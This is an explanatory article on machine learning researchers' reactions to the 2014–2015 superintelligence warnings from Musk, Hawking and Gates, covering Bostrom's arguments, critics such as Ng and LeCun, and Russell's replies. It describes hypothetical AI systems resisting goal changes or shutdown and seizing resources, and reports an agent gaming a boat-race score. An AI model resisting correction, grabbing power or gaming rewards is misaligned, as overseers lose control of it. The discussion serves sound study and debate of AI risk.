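# How machine learning researchers reacted to the superintelligence warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates, 2014 to 2015

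## What Musk, Hawking and Gates said, and what they took from Bostrom

In 2014 and 2015, Tesla and SpaceX chief Elon Musk, Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control. None of them did research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Of the many machine learning researchers who responded, some thought the worry was premature, some called it hype that would hurt their field, and some agreed with it.

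The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for worrying about superintelligence, by which he means a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) spends some 260 pages on the prospect of such a machine. Musk recommended the book. Its links to Hawking and Gates are looser, and all three said far less than Bostrom wrote, so it helps to understand his argument first.

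### Bostrom's argument

The book opens with a fable. Some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it to help them build nests. One of them asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others reply that taming sounds hard and finding an egg is hard enough, so they should start with that. They fly off to search, and the two or three who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame owls without having one to practice on.

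The reasoning behind the fable begins with an argument about goals that Bostrom (2012) had made two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have superhuman skill at these things and use it only to count the grains of sand on one beach, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

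Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily abandon a pointless goal, or come to see what is right and act on it. He first cites David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument does not depend on Hume being correct. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be excellent at working out how to achieve its goals and still lack the faculty needed to understand those truths. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine a goal that respects people. Bostrom thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

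Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal, so capable systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same ones. This would make a machine's behaviour somewhat predictable even if its goal could be anything. A machine built to calculate pi next year has a reason to still exist then, even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since with a different goal it would not do the calculation. Bostrom's other examples are acquiring resources, better technology and greater intelligence. Stephen Omohundro had made much the same point in 2008 and spoken of "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to. He also allows exceptions, such as an agent that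 might rewrite its own goals to show others that it will keep a bargain.

None of this would be dangerous in a weak system, so the argument also needs power, and here the speed of progress matters. An intelligence explosion is a supposed process in which a machine improves its own design and each improvement speeds the next. Bostrom treats its pace as a ratio, with the skilled effort that goes into improving the system on top and the system's resistance to improvement underneath. Once the system does the improving itself, the top of the ratio grows with every gain. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a step-by-step reconstruction, lists a further premise: that such a machine would have the means to bring any resources on earth under its control, people included. The conclusion in that reconstruction has two hedges in it. An explosion is "a serious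 possibility", and existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" if one happens. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

Bostrom argued that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so they would probably get only one attempt. They would therefore have to solve the control problem before building the system. The control problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend.

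People later attributed much to this argument that is not in it. In his preface Bostrom denies that a big breakthrough is at hand and says only that superintelligence seems "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. He reports surveys of several expert groups, whose combined median answers put the chance of machines able to do most human jobs at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He warns that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and he thought that the answers put too little weight on late dates. But he gave a higher chance than the respondents did to superintelligence following soon after human-level machines. The argument also doesn't require a machine that hates people. The sand-counter has no feelings about them, and the 2012 paper begins with a warning against reading human motives into machines. Nor does the machine have to be conscious, because Bostrom's definition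 of superintelligence leaves open whether such a system would experience anything. He also writes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong".

Still, some of the alarm was in Bostrom's own writing. In the same preface, he calls superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of British press coverage, quotes another line, in which Bostrom compares humanity facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb.

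### The warnings, May 2014 to January 2015

The earliest of the warnings was an article that appeared before Bostrom's book and owed nothing to it. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent ran it under a headline that begins with *Stephen Hawking*. Nerlich dates it to 1 May 2014, but an earlier version was in circulation by 22 April, when Wei quoted from it in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

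Prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, the four authors wrote that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They saw no physical law preventing matter from being arranged to compute better than a brain. Such machines could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Vernor Vinge and to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether it can be controlled at all. They also discussed the benefits (an end to war, disease and poverty) and nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons and lost jobs. They asked whether, if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would just tell them to call when they got here.

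The Independent article does not mention Bostrom, but it lists the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, among four non-profit bodies doing serious research on the subject. Another of the four was the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on its advisory board, according to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). In his book's acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Russell, Tegmark and Musk, but not Hawking or Gates, for discussions that helped to clarify his thinking. So the article and the book came from one small circle of people who shared ideas, but the article is not a summary of the book.

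Musk had also begun warning about AI before he cited Bostrom's book. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain, to "keep an eye" on AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). In August he tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) dates the tweet to 3 August, while Live Science gives 2 August. In a second tweet, Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one.

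On 24 October an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field and whether AI was close to ready. The Daily Dot published his full answer in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. He guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat", said he was increasingly inclined to want national or international regulatory oversight, and added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He then described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. This is roughly the control problem, although a demon, unlike Bostrom's machine, is wicked before anyone summons it.

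Musk did not mean to publish his next statement. In November 2014 a comment under his name appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's essays, and soon disappeared, but a Reddit user had saved a screenshot. Musk had written, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. He said that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, a London laboratory in which he had invested, could know how fast the field was moving. He added that the leading companies saw the danger and believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones off the internet, but "that remains to be seen".

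Some readers suspected that a crank had written the message, but Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote it as an email to the site's founder, John Brockman, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The exact wording is slightly less certain. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* quotes him as saying "artificial general intelligence" where other copies have only "artificial intelligence", and includes a sentence, missing from other copies, in which he calls himself "super pro technology".

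Musk's prediction was also less clear than the press made it seem. Business Insider ran the headline *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, but his comment didn't mention robots. The opening post of *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum discussion from the same days, points out that "something seriously dangerous" could be any disaster worse than a stock market crash and need not involve superintelligence, though it also describes Musk's dates as early compared with most. They were certainly earlier than anything in Bostrom. Musk's window closed in 2024 at the latest, while the experts Bostrom cited gave even human-level machines only a one in ten chance by 2022.

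Hawking gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, when a question about the new system he used to speak led him to AI in general. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In the fuller version that Rappler carried, he began by saying that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. The comparison with the *Terminator* films in Rappler's report is the reporter's, not Hawking's.

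Gates spoke last, on 28 January 2015, after the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on AI research and Musk had promised $10 million for work on safety. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* gives his reply: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. But Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quotes an interview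 from the week before in which he said he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". Gates did not name Bostrom. A reporter at The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Musk's concerns back to Bostrom.

The table sets each statement against the steps of Bostrom's argument.

| Date | Statement | In common with Bostrom | Missing | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in The Independent | Self-improving machines; doubt about control; research beforehand | Why a machine's goals might clash with ours | Weapons and jobs; the alien message |
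| 3 August 2014 | Musk's tweets | The scale of the danger; a pointer to the book | All the reasoning | The comparison with nuclear weapons |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk at MIT | Makers who wrongly trust their own control | Goals; self-preservation; speed | A malevolent demon; regulation |
| November 2014 | Musk's Edge comment | Fast progress; doubt about containment | Goals; self-preservation | Danger within five to ten years |
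| 2 December 2014 | Hawking to the BBC | Self-redesign at a growing rate | Goals; any remedy | Slow human evolution as the handicap |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates on Reddit | Concern now about something decades away | All the reasoning | A harmless first stage of job automation |

No row includes the step about goals. Musk did include it once, at a *Vanity Fair* conference. According to Business Insider, he imagined a program whose only function is to get rid of spam email and which works out that the best way is to get rid of humans. The joke illustrates both orthogonality and instrumental reasoning. Hawking made the point too, and Nerlich found that by 2017 the British press was quoting his remark that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". Neither remark was among those that made the headlines in 2014.

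The omission matters because people who hear only that machines will become very clever and then destroy us have to guess why, and they are likely to guess that the machine becomes conscious or malicious. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), for example, looked for "the first glimmers of monstrous sentience gestating in today's code", found none, and called the fear baseless. That is a fair reply to Musk's talk of a demon, but Bostrom had not predicted sentience or said that the danger was in today's code.

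### What machine learning could do, and who counted as a researcher

Bostrom's survey of AI runs to about 2013. By then, programs had beaten the best humans at chess, Othello, Scrabble and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Speech recognition worked well enough for him to draft fragments of the book with it, automated border gates recognised faces, and machine translation was imperfect but usable. Essentially every system was narrow, good at one task and useless at others. The newest results came from deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers. One such network had won the main image recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, and in February 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned dozens of old Atari video games using only the screen and the score. The program impressed specialists but was very far from a machine that could redesign itself. Design News (2015) reports that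 Gates, in the session where he gave his warning, still expected vision, speech understanding and translation to become "very good" only over the next ten years. Even so, progress could be faster than close observers expected. Go programs played like strong amateurs in 2012, and Bostrom thought that they might beat the world champion in about a decade, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players alive, in March 2016.

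Researchers were also wary of grand claims because the field had been through AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed after promises went unmet. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, one of the older generation, complaining that concern for "respectability" had led his colleagues to concentrate on modest aids to human thought instead of human-level intelligence. Researchers who had spent their careers avoiding bold promises about AI were unlikely to welcome warnings that it could lead to catastrophe.

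Press reports from these months usually say "AI researchers", which is too broad a term because AI includes robotics, planning and logic as well as machine learning. Nilsson, for example, worked on search, planning, knowledge representation and robots. Machine learning researchers, who published research in that field or led laboratories that did, knew first-hand what the systems behind the excitement could and could not do. The Popular Science writer chose his interviewees for that background, among them Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, but called them "genuine A.I. researchers". Russell, whose textbook had taught AI to many students, was also an AI researcher, and he had signed his name next to Hawking's nine months earlier.

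## Researchers who thought the warnings premature

Some of the researchers who disagreed with Musk told him so over dinner. On 19 November 2014 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited him to his home in Palo Alto, along with two senior researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. LeCun, who ran the laboratory, was there. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reports that the Facebook side tried without success to convince Musk that he was wrong. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk said, as LeCun remembered it. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, and Metz does not say which arguments the researchers used. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

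Just after Gates's Reddit session, the Popular Science writer Erik Sofge published answers from LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious, the company Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI. Sofge thought the common theme was time, and that none of them expected superintelligence to take anyone by surprise. In March, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) contrasted Gates's worry with the views of scientists who did not share it.

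The researchers who thought the warnings premature made several arguments. Some said human-level AI was too distant for anyone to do useful work on its dangers. Others said a machine can be intelligent without having a will of its own, let alone a will to dominate. The founders of Vicarious argued that nobody would build a superintelligence suddenly or by accident. People often treated these arguments as one, but they have different weaknesses. None of them implies that superintelligence is impossible, and most of the researchers who made them accepted that it might exist one day.

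### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell was still responding to him four years later. Ng had previously taught AI at Stanford and founded Google Brain, whose neural network learned on its own to recognise cats in videos.

Around January 2015, Ng told Wired that talk of superintelligence was "a distraction" from serious issues and that robot truck drivers deserved more worry than the Terminator. In another interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His remarks to Wired didn't include this comparison, but it was in circulation by 27 February, when Siegel (2015) shared the Splinter interview with readers of the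 website Robohub. In another version of the comparison from 2015, which *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes, he allowed that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future".

In 2016 Ng made the comparison on Quora, a question-and-answer site. There, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote of "evil superintelligence" and added that we haven't even landed on the planet yet. That March he told a San Francisco conference that he didn't mind people starting committees to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He was still making the comparison in 2017, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

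The short versions leave out the best part. On their own they sound like a claim that the danger is silly. In the long interview, Ng imagined a colonised Mars hundreds of years from now, where people are dying of pollution and somebody asks how he can fail to care about them. His answer was, "it's just not productive to work on that right now". With the rest of what he said in 2015 and 2016, the argument goes roughly like this:

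1. No realistic path leads from current systems to a machine that could threaten humanity, because human-level AI needs significantly different algorithms and ideas.
2. Nobody knows when those ideas will come, and it may take hundreds or even thousands of years.
3. Until they come, nobody can work productively on making such a machine safe.
4. AI will cause other harms much sooner, above all the loss of jobs, and people who work on the remote danger are not working on those.
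5. So AI researchers should leave the remote danger alone for now.

Ng supported the opening premise with the example of machine translation. English-to-Chinese translation programs, he said, had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a small fraction of that material. He concluded that humans must learn by a very different method, which nobody had yet found.

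He often spoke of AI becoming sentient or turning evil, but the argument applies equally to the fear of a machine that is neither sentient nor evil and that nobody can control.

Ng's timescale is a bigger problem. When he said "hundreds of years" he also said that he didn't know, and he wrote on Quora that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come, which means he couldn't rule out an early one. Other sceptics gave much shorter timescales. LeCun said in 2017 that researchers were decades away from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

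Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He also thought Mars was the wrong comparison. The worry about Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas people were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. According to TIME, his 2019 book also reuses the Independent article's example of a message from aliens, this time answered with an out-of-office reply.

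The asteroid analogy shows that a threat's distance in time is not by itself a reason to wait. It is a weaker answer to Ng's point about whether anyone could work on the problem productively, because engineers know what an asteroid is and roughly what it would take to deflect one, while nobody in 2015 knew how a dangerous AI would work internally.

Russell responded to this by doing some of the work. Scientific American published his principles for a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values, and which starts out unsure what those values are and learns about them by observing people's choices. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something that person doesn't want, and stopping would then serve its purpose better. The reasoning concerns the machine's objective, so researchers can study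 it without knowing which algorithms future machines will use. It is uncertain whether the reasoning would hold for a real superintelligence.

### What a delay costs

To see how much depends on lead time, suppose the control problem takes 40 years of research to solve and nobody is sure when superintelligence will arrive. The chances in the table are illustrative, not anyone's forecast.

| Superintelligence arrives in | Chance | Research starts now, ends in year 40 | Research starts in 20 years, ends in year 60 |
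|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10% | Too late | Too late |
| 50 years | 20% | In time | Too late |
| 100 years | 30% | In time | In time |
| 300 years | 40% | In time | In time |
| **Chance of being too late** | | **10%** | **30%** |

Waiting 20 years triples the chance of being too late, even though the average arrival time is 162 years and the most likely is 300. All of the extra risk comes from the possibility that superintelligence arrives in 50 years. So Ng needs to show that early arrival is unlikely enough to ignore, not just that superintelligence is probably centuries away.

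The expert surveys in Bostrom's book, with their even odds of human-level machines by 2040 and 90% by 2075, left less room than this. A 25-year research programme that began in 2015 would have had an even chance of finishing before such machines, and one that began in 2050 would have had a 10% chance. (Superintelligence might come some time after human-level machines, which would improve both figures.)

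Ng's premise about productive work changes this calculation, however. Suppose that safety research is worthless until the key ideas behind superintelligence exist, and that those ideas appear 15 years before the machine does. Then nobody gains anything by starting early, whichever row of the table is true. Researchers would not solve a 40-year problem in time for any of the four dates, and would solve a 10-year problem in time for all four even if they waited for the ideas. Ng and Russell therefore disagree less about dates than they seem to, and mainly about whether work done in advance is useful.

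### Intelligence without a will of its own

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought people were assuming that a smart computer would create its own goals and have its own will, but he believed that intelligence and free will are entirely different things. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI* quotes both him and Michael Littman of Brown University. Littman worried about near-term problems with AI, such as automated traders crashing the economy or power grids overreacting and cutting off electricity, but he thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on us.

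LeCun made the same distinction between intelligence and autonomy in his answers to Popular Science. He said that some people had asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards, and remarked that most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. His remark about their backgrounds doesn't answer their question. He was kinder to Musk, calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

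He gave his reasons more fully on Quora, as City AM reported in *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*. He argued that we assume intelligence comes with human drives because the only highly intelligent beings we have met are other people. But the desire to dominate is a human trait that only some people have, he said, and a machine would be violent or jealous only if somebody built that in. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, written three years later with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun (2019) traced the survival instinct to evolution, which AI never went through. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* highlights their claim that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself.

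Bostrom would agree with that, since it is very nearly his orthogonality thesis. He and LeCun disagree about what happens once people have given a machine a goal. Bostrom thinks the goal is enough to make the machine dangerous, even if it has no drive to dominate.

Suppose a town gives a machine 100 hectares to divide between factories and farms and tells it to maximise factory output. If output grows with the land that factories have, the best plan is 100 hectares of factories and no farms. The plan has no farms because the objective leaves out food, not because the machine is hostile to farms or the people they feed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes Russell's statement of the general rule. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them and *k* is less than *n*, will often push the remaining variables to extreme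 values. In the town, *n* is two and *k* is one. People may hate the result if they care about one of the variables that the objective leaves out.

Metz describes a mild case at OpenAI, which trained a system to score as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game. The system got its points by spinning in circles, colliding with stone walls and ramming other boats. It was nowhere near superintelligent, and nobody had built any aggression into it.

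In a half-joking Facebook post of February 2016, LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off, and no brakes. He assumed that somebody would have to design the machine to be malevolent. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he didn't know of anyone who was worried about malevolent AI, and that Bostrom's book was concerned with intermediate goals that happen to harm people. LeCun also wrote that any danger was at least a few decades off, and Muehlhauser pointed out that he and Bostrom had been saying that all along.

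LeCun later responded to the argument about intermediate goals. In Russell's version, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to protect itself. In the reply that Parlons Futur preserves, LeCun said that this reason disappears once the robot has brought the coffee, and you can then turn it off. He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said they would also have to be rather incompetent not to include a way to add terms to the objective when the machine does something unforeseen.

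LeCun is right about the coffee robot, because its job has an end. But people would want a superintelligence for jobs with no obvious end, like running a company or curing diseases, and even the coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the coffee. Adding new terms to a machine's objective later is also harder than it sounds if Bostrom is right that the machine has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. LeCun and Russell both want a machine that accepts correction, but LeCun thinks any competent engineer would build one, while Russell thinks researchers have to replace the standard method, because giving a machine a fixed objective can't produce one.

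In the Facebook post, LeCun proposed another safeguard, a specialised AI whose only purpose is to destroy the dangerous one, and he finished with "Checkmate". He had labelled the post as not really serious, but he made the same proposal on Quora, where he compared the specialised AI to a virus that can kill a person of superior intelligence. Both times he assumed that the two machines would have the same computing resources. That assumption removes most of the difficulty, because Bostrom worries about a system that has already got ahead of everything else. The proposal also assumes that people can control the second machine.

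According to Gizmodo, a reporter in an interview with Axios asked LeCun about a hedge fund's program that is told to maximise returns and, without any malice, finds that the best way is to buy a lot of food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has checks and balances, and that rules and laws already stop profit-seeking companies from wrecking the economy. He did not argue that the program would lack the will to do it. The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil* objected that businesses do plenty of damage in spite of those rules. Another difficulty is that laws restrain companies because no company is more capable than the rest of society, whereas a superintelligence, by definition, might be.

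Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, held that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had set for it, yet fail to understand that it was causing those people problems. Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, used the example of a robot asked to dry up some spilled water. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*, George (2016) thought it very unlikely that a robot could devise a way to dry up the world's oceans without seeing why that would be a problem.

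This objection is strong against stories in which a brilliant machine doesn't understand that people object to what it is doing. It is much weaker against Bostrom, whose machine may understand this well. Russell replied to Brooks that the machine may well know about the trouble it is causing, but has no reason to treat it as trouble, because nobody included it in the goal. He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Still, Brooks and George may be partly right about how engineers will build such machines. If a machine has to understand what people mean before it can have general intelligence, engineers can at least use that understanding when they try to make the machine act on what people mean.

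### Neither suddenly nor by accident

Above George's answer, Popular Science printed the line "Artificial superintelligence isn’t something that will be created suddenly or by accident." His company, Vicarious, did not think there was any danger to guard against yet, although it was one of the companies Musk was watching for danger. According to Mangalindan (2015), in *In development*, Vicarious was a San Francisco start-up with $70 million in backing that wanted to build software able to think and learn much as people do, and both Musk and Zuckerberg had invested in it. Sofge asked the other founder, D. Scott Phoenix, how much time and money the company spent guarding against superintelligence. Sofge concluded from the reply that it spent nothing, and that the subject was "simply not on their radar".

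George gave his reasons a year later, in the article with the ocean-drying robot. The World Economic Forum had first published it under the blunter title *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all*. He thought that Siri, Watson and self-driving cars had reached about the level of our reptile ancestors, and that the ability to imagine, reason and adapt was still many years and several fundamental discoveries away. He expected teams of scientists to get there in steps, such as a robot that could treat Ebola patients or clean up nuclear waste at Fukushima. They would probably announce each one, since it would interest the public and make money. He also argued that researchers would have to teach computers common sense before they reached even the first level of general AI, so machines that made disastrously stupid decisions would never get that far.

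If George was right, the world would get plenty of warning, and people could deal with each problem as it came. LeCun held a similar view of secrecy. "If you can’t publish, it’s not research," he wrote on Quora.

Fortune published George's article on 26 January 2016. The next day, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none a few months earlier. Metz reports that two weeks before the announcement, LeCun, who headed a rival laboratory, had said such a machine was unlikely to exist. Although Go is one narrow game and DeepMind kept the result secret for only a few months, this was the kind of milestone George expected people to share, and LeCun did not know that anyone had reached it.

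Slow progress towards human-level AI is also weak evidence about what happens afterwards, since Bostrom's intelligence explosion could follow decades of human research. A better reply to him is that self-improvement would itself be slow. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a technical version of this argument. It treats the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which predicts the world by updating its beliefs as evidence comes in, and finds important limits on how much such a reasoner can gain by modifying itself. For instance, rewriting its own code gives it no new evidence about the world. This is a real obstacle for a machine cut off from outside data, but it matters less for one that can collect more data on the internet.

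Bostrom's concern was that a team could give a superintelligence the wrong goal, even after years of careful work on everything else. He never supposed that somebody would build one by mistake while working on something else. Vicarious was trying to build human-level AI.

Some sceptics lost patience with the discussion. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, the writer Sam Harris argued that an arms race in AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him. According to Metz, Brooks was implying that nobody could prove Harris right or wrong. Etzioni then said that current systems were too limited to justify spending so much time on superintelligence. Later that year, in his Strachey Lecture at Oxford, Brooks called the phrase "artificial general intelligence" a bit of "over marketing". Brooks was right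 that Harris had no experiment to support his argument, but the sceptics' prediction that there would be plenty of time was no easier to test.

### LeCun and Ng after ChatGPT

LeCun has changed his mind more about the technology than about the danger. He told TIME, for its feature *Yann LeCun*, that he and others in the field had been surprised by how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, work. He did not think that making them bigger would lead to human intelligence, and he called fears for humanity's existence "preposterous". According to PC Gamer, he told another reporter that the threat was "complete B.S." and that AI was dumber than a cat. On a World Economic Forum panel, while he was still at Meta, Facebook's parent company, he described current AI as very useful but not quite where he wanted it to be.

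LeCun has since left Meta. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His research interests there include world models, which are a machine's internal picture of how things in the world behave. He still expects advanced machines to lack human drives, but he now has a design for keeping them in check. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* describes this design, which he calls objective-driven AI, in which engineers write an unbreachable guardrail into the machine's objective. It is a proposed solution to the control problem, and it has to overcome Russell's objection that engineers can't write down everything people care about.

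By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Ng was talking less about how far off superintelligence was and more about what would be lost by slowing AI development. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he and LeCun opposed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Ng argued that a pause would do a lot of harm by delaying valuable uses in education and health care. LeCun said few people really believed that somebody might turn on a general AI and have it quickly eliminate humanity.

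Progress since 2015 has been very uneven, and it has not disproved the forecast of "hundreds of years", which only the arrival of superintelligence could do. In December 2025, Radiolab (2025) reported on tests in which AI agents struggled to press a lever or notice an edge, tasks that mice and pigeons manage easily. Stephen Cave, who discussed the tests on the programme, said that these systems lack the common sense of a mouse but do much better than people at mathematics.

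Ng's evidence has held up less well than his forecast. Machine translation has since become good, using programs that are still trained on far more text than any person could read. He was right that they learn differently from people, but this limited them much less than he expected. The new programs also came out of deep learning, where he had seen no realistic path to danger. LeCun doubts that deep learning will lead to superintelligence.

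LeCun's estimates now start much earlier than Ng's did. In AIPressRoom's *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*, he said there was no question that machines would eventually be smarter than humans, and that "it could be years, it could be centuries". According to the 21st Century Chronicle, he told reporters it would take years, if not decades. He takes this as a reason for calm because he expects gradual advances, with no single moment when somebody switches on a superintelligence. But anyone who thinks that safety research takes decades and can usefully begin early would see a range that starts at "years" as a reason to begin now.

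## The charge that the warnings were hype and would provoke a backlash

Ng called talk of superintelligence a distraction. A more serious complaint was that the warnings were hype and that the field would later suffer a backlash. Funders had lost faith in AI before, after its promoters made claims that turned out to be false. Some researchers thought frightening claims could do the same harm as hopeful ones.

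### The winters that researchers remembered

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when the field was well funded. At that year's meeting of the main American AI association, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big government programmes failed, every start-up went under and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* explains that the name alluded to nuclear winter. McDermott called his scenario unlikely, but by the end of the decade much of it was coming true.

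The boom depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write after interviewing specialists. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives a typical estimate of $1 billion invested in 1985 alone. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation boasted that two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But expert systems were unreliable on cases their rules didn't cover, and the rules needed regular updates. By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff keeping them up to date.

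Many of the programs ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language Lisp. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the start-ups of the period, puts the market for them at $200 million in 1986. Phillips writes that because of the hype, people bought machines they did not know what to do with, and that by 1987 everyone who wanted one had one. The price of a machine from Symbolics, the market leader, fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Its rival Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, and Symbolics did so in January 1993. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had launched a ten-year, $1 billion computing programme in 1983. At the end of 1987 it gave up on the programme's showpiece, a self-driving vehicle.

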